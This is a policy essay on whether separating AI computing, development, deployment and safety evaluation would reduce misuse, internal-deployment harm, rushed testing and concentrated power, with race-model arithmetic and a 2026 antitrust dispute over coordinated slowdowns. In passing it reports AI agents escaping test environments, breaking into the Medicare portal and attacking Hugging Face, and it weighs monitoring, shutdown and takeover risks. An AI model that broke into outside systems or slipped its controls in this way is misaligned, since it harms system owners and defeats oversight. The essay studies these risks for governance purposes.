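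Handovers still sometimes fail, even with better institutions. RAIB's *Derailment of a passenger train near Walton-on-Thames* (2025) describes a train that hit a loose piece of rail at around 85 miles an hour, after a work team mistakenly left it behind over the weekend. An engineer had inspected the track before it reopened, but nobody had properly told the engineer what work the team had done. An AI assessor who received only a finished model and a short summary would be in a similar position. This is a good reason to give assessors the access to records and staff that the FRONTIER Act promises.

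The question of who had to slow the trains at Hatfield would also come up in AI. If an agent escapes its test environment, the developer can stop the model, the cloud company can shut off the machines, and the company running the test may be able to disconnect the agent from the internet. Each might wait for another that may know more or have less to lose from a false alarm. The rules should name one company that has to act, and protect the others from being sued if they act first.

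## Which AI risks each separation would reach

A government could separate computing power from development, development from deployment, or development from safety evaluation. Each separation reduces a risk only if holding both roles gave a company a reason to create or hide it. The value of each separation depends largely on the risk, because an outsider misusing a public model is a different problem from a model doing damage inside the company that built it.

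### A criminal with a subscription

Suppose a subscriber uses Nimbus's model to plan an attack on a hospital's computers. Nimbus has some reason to keep its safeguards loose, because strict ones also annoy innocent customers. Selling the cloud business would not remove that reason, and the new cloud company would also earn money from every request the attacker sent.

Separating development from deployment would change more. Nimbus would supply its model to other companies, which would sell it to the public. These deployers could drop a developer whose model kept getting them into trouble, although a deployer competing on price might prefer a permissive model. The split would also divide the work of stopping an attack. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.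 But the deployer would see the user's account, the payment card and a week of suspicious questions. A law would have to make deployers watch for these signs and report them to the developer, or the warning might not reach it.

An independent evaluator has no subscription revenue to protect, so it can report frankly that a model is good at finding flaws in hospital software. The report helps most before release, but it is of little use unless a rule specifies which results should stop a release. After release, someone still has to monitor accounts.

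### When the developer is its own customer

Nimbus's researchers might have thousands of copies of a new model writing code and running experiments months before anyone can buy it. One of those copies could break into an outside computer, as an OpenAI agent did with the Australian Medicare portal. A law that barred developers from selling to the public would not apply, because Nimbus would be using the model internally.

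If the model is ready in March and would go on sale in July, a ban on sales does nothing for the first four months. After that, it might make matters slightly worse, because a company that can't sell its best model directly has more reason to profit from using it internally.

Internal use is also becoming more important. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He fears that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

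The strictest separation would forbid a developer from using its own frontier models for research. This ban would be very hard to define. Developers train models partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, so they can't train a model without running it. If one model writes practice tasks for the next, an inspector would have to decide whether that is training or research. Two developers could get around the ban by using each other's models, and their research would continue almost as fast. The ban would also stop some useful safety work, such as Anthropic's use of Claude to review millions of test transcripts.

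A less drastic separation would hand each finished model to an unrelated company, a custodian, which would run it for every user, including Nimbus's own researchers. The custodian would keep records, limit what agents could reach and shut them off if necessary, so Nimbus could no longer skip monitoring to save time. But safety researchers often need to look inside a model, and sending it requests through another company may not be enough. A custodian with only a few clients would also hesitate to cut off a client. Training and early testing would stay at Nimbus, so the custodian might not oversee tests like the one whose agents attacked Hugging Face.

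Functional separation would probably be better value. A separate unit inside Nimbus would control access to new models and release each one to the research teams only after an independent assessor had approved it. The unit's managers would still share in Nimbus's profits, so the assessor would have to stay and monitor what the agents did after approval. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September are close to this kind of assessor. They would have much the same access as an employee and would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models.

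If the new model doubles the speed of research, three months of work with it produce as much as six months without it. A developer that kept it out of its research during three months of testing would therefore fall three months of ordinary work behind a rival that did not wait. If Nimbus spends $1 billion a month on research, making up that work at the old speed would cost $3 billion. Nimbus would have a strong reason to start using the model in its research before testing ended, and a $1 million fine like California's would not stop it.

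Even with an honest assessor, someone has to decide how far a developer may automate its research. In November, Amodei proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, much like those in the SAFE AI draft. These limits are conduct rules. Structural separation is a poor substitute for them, because any owner of the research business gains from faster research. A separate cloud company could switch off Nimbus's machines in an emergency, but it would struggle to tell research agents from other heavy use.

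### Tests cut short

Selling the cloud, as in the earlier example, would not change what Nimbus gains by launching early. If Nimbus could no longer deploy its own model, it would lose the chance to sign up the public first, but it would still want to sign contracts with deployers before its rivals did, and the deployers might also hurry to launch.

Even with an independent evaluator, Nimbus could deliver the model late and ask for an answer by Friday, so the evaluator would need a guaranteed amount of time. If every frontier model had to spend 30 days with evaluators, no developer could get ahead by allowing only ten. Developers would still have a reason to finish training first, and might cut corners before the 30 days began. Evaluators already inside the company would be more likely to notice if they did.

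### Too much power in one company

Separating computing power from development helps most where one company could dominate by denying its rivals chips. A ban on deployment would stop Nimbus from favoring its own coding assistant over those of its business customers. But a developer with a much better model than anyone else's could become very powerful without owning a cloud or an app, especially if it kept the model for itself. An evaluator could tell the government about such a model, which would at least make a secret lead harder to maintain.

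In August 2026 Amodei and David Sacks, the White House technology adviser, argued publicly about this risk. The argument began on *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts, when an investor, Gavin Baker, said he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called the claim "complete and utter nonsense," according to *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks repeated his accusation that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow.

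In a reply on X, Amodei rejected the choice between concentrating AI in a few hands and spreading it freely. He argued that fair procedures can protect people from power, much as courts protect the weak better than vigilantes do. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or training costs. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing. He thought publishing a model's weights would not solve this, because power would move to whoever had the most chips.

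Sacks answered on August 17 with a nine-point post, which 高 summarizes. He said that critics like him objected to an industry using its money and organization to shape the rules for its own benefit, and that they did not oppose all regulation. He pointed to Anthropic's lobbying operation and its hiring of former Biden officials. In his account, Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to spread, while Sacks's side sees that power as a reason not to concentrate it.

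Amodei is more persuasive about small companies, since a rule can't do much harm to a start-up that is exempt from it. But a start-up loses that protection once it succeeds, and by then the established companies may have helped write the tests. Neither man argued for a breakup, although Amodei's point about chips is a good argument for one. If whoever has the most chips ends up with the most power, it matters a great deal whether chip owners also own models. A split would not make training cheaper, though, so only a few companies could afford it either way.

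| Risk | Split | Incentive it removes | Incentive it leaves | Conduct rule still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a public model | Computing from development | The cloud's reason to protect its own model's sales | Both companies earn more as use grows | Customer checks by the cloud |
| Misuse of a public model | Development from deployment | The developer's direct interest in subscriptions | The deployer's interest in subscriptions | Account monitoring and misuse reports |
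| Misuse of a public model | Development from evaluation | The tester's reason to overlook dangerous abilities | The developer's reason to keep safeguards loose | A standard for release, and monitoring afterward |
| Harm during internal deployment | Computing from development | The cloud's reason to overlook its own agents | The gain from faster research | Limits on internal agents, and emergency shutdown |
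| Harm during internal deployment | Development from deployment | None, if the ban covers only sales | The gain from faster research | Approval before internal use |
| Harm during internal deployment | Development from evaluation | The tester's reason to approve a risky model | The gain from faster research | Continuous access for evaluators, and speed limits |
| Shortened tests | Computing from development | Almost none | The gain from launching first | A minimum testing period |
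| Shortened tests | Development from deployment | The gain from reaching the public first | The gain from reaching deployers first | A minimum period, with results for deployers |
| Shortened tests | Development from evaluation | The tester's share in the launch | The developer's reason to rush the tester | A minimum period, and power to block release |
| Outsized power | Computing from development | The gain from denying rivals chips | The gain from having the best model | Fair access when chips are scarce |
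| Outsized power | Development from deployment | The gain from favoring its own products | The gain from keeping the best model for itself | Disclosure of unreleased models |
| Outsized power | Development from evaluation | The tester's reason to hide a model's abilities | All the commercial gains | Reports to the government, and limits on how it uses them |

*What three splits would do about four AI risks.*

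### More rivals or poorer ones

A split could speed up the race between developers by giving newcomers fair access to chips. It could also slow the race by cutting off funding, since Google can pay for Gemini partly out of its cloud profits.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams try to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (enough to prevent a disaster). A team's speed is its skill minus its care. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's care.

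In the harshest case, every team knows the others' skill and thinks that losing is as bad as a disaster. The runner-up is then willing to drop all its precautions to win, so the leader can afford only as much care as its lead allows:

winner's care = leader's skill − runner-up's skill

If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead among n teams is 1/(n + 1). Going from two teams to five shrinks the average lead from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises the chance of disaster from 2/3 to 5/6.

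The model's reasoning helps to sort out the dispute, though nobody should take its probabilities literally. In the model, more rivals add to the danger because they tend to shrink the leader's lead. A split that gave cheap chips to the companies just behind the leader would therefore make things more dangerous, while one that took cloud profits away from a close follower could reduce the danger. In September, Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so separating clouds from models might hold back Google and SpaceX more than the leader. A ban on partial stakes would hurt Anthropic too, because Amazon and Google have invested in it.

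A longer lead is also dangerous because it gives the leader more power. The leader may not use the lead to work on safety, either. Amodei thinks leading the field helps Anthropic pull other companies toward better practices, but he admits that it also speeds everyone up.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) used a different model in *To Regulate or Not* and found that the number of competitors mattered less than how soon one of them could win. When a win was close, companies that ignored safety came first, which harmed everyone else. When it was further off, society did better under some conditions if companies took risks. These results held for two competitors and for several. If a decisive lead in AI is only a few years away, a government has reason to worry about haste under both models, but it has much reason to worry about adding rivals only under the first.

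### The request to slow down together

Competitors could also slow the race by agreement, without anyone selling a business. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. In his September essay, Amodei went further and asked developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.

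Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* described in 2025 how people inside the companies worried about antitrust scrutiny, even though cooperation might prevent a race to the bottom. Amodei later suggested that the government could mediate the talks or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting. But OpenAI was also asking Congress whether a coordinated slowdown could break the law, according to *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026).

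The government's response was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought the regulations would keep newcomers out and the exemption would make this worse. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption, but the waiver in Amodei's essay is narrow.

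On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation.

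Eleven days later, the White House announced its accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves." The companies got some encouragement to regulate themselves, but not to slow down together.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable for an agreement on when to release products, which could easily protect profits as well as the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the request a ruse. The case for letting rivals compare dangerous test results is much stronger. Lawfare published a proposal for the antitrust agencies to say in advance that they would weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith safety research instead of treating it as automatically illegal. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)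 still included debate over whether existing law could allow a coordinated slowdown.

A breakup is meant to make companies compete, whereas an exemption lets them act together. Every extra developer a breakup creates is also one more company that has to join any agreement. Lawfare reports that one leading developer has said it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. That might work with three such companies, but if there were ten, one holdout could undo the agreement.

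A conduct rule avoids most of this difficulty. If the government sets the same speed limit for every frontier developer, the developers don't have to agree with one another, and any that refuses to comply is breaking the law. Independent evaluators would still have to check that each company was obeying.

### Weights, borders and time

Splitting roles can increase the number of companies that hold a model's weights. Anthropic's models already run on machines that other companies own, and a ban on developers deploying their own models might lead some deployers to ask for copies. If each company holding the weights has a 2 percent chance of having them stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is nearly 10 percent with five holders (1 − 0.98⁵). A developer can avoid much of this added risk by keeping the weights in one place, letting deployers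 send requests over the internet and letting evaluators work inside its building.

No separation can do much once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone with enough chips can then run the model. An evaluator can still test it before release, but a mistake is very hard to reverse. The industry mostly favors open weights. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published a letter supporting them on July 24, 2026, with Nvidia, Meta and IBM among the signatories. OpenAI and Google signed later, and 高 reports that Anthropic was the only leading developer that did not.

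An American breakup would also leave foreign developers free to keep their chips, models and testers together. If joint design gives them an advantage, the split could shrink the American lead and add to the pressure to rush. The government could bar American clouds and deployers from offering foreign models that had not passed the required tests, but that is a conduct rule and would not cover what foreign developers did at home. Amodei's plan leaves this to negotiation with China, and he praises the White House for moving to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

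The most serious limit is time. AT&T's breakup took about two years even after the company agreed to it, and a contested one can take far longer. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that antitrust enforcement after the fact can't keep pace with technology markets. A law that banned certain combinations in advance would avoid a trial over each company's past behavior, but the companies would still need time to find buyers and separate their systems. If Congress passed such a law in mid-2027 and gave them two years to comply, the split would take effect in mid-2029. If AI were progressing twice as fast as before, it would advance as much in those two years as it used to in four.

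Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Even if that capability arrives two years later than he feared, a divestiture might come too late. Separating evaluation can be much faster, since METR's staff were working inside Anthropic a month after the company committed to embedded evaluators.

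While it waited for a sale, Nimbus would also have less reason to spend money on security for a business it was about to lose, and some of its best safety staff might leave. A law requiring the split would need to keep the testing and security rules in force until the new owner took over.
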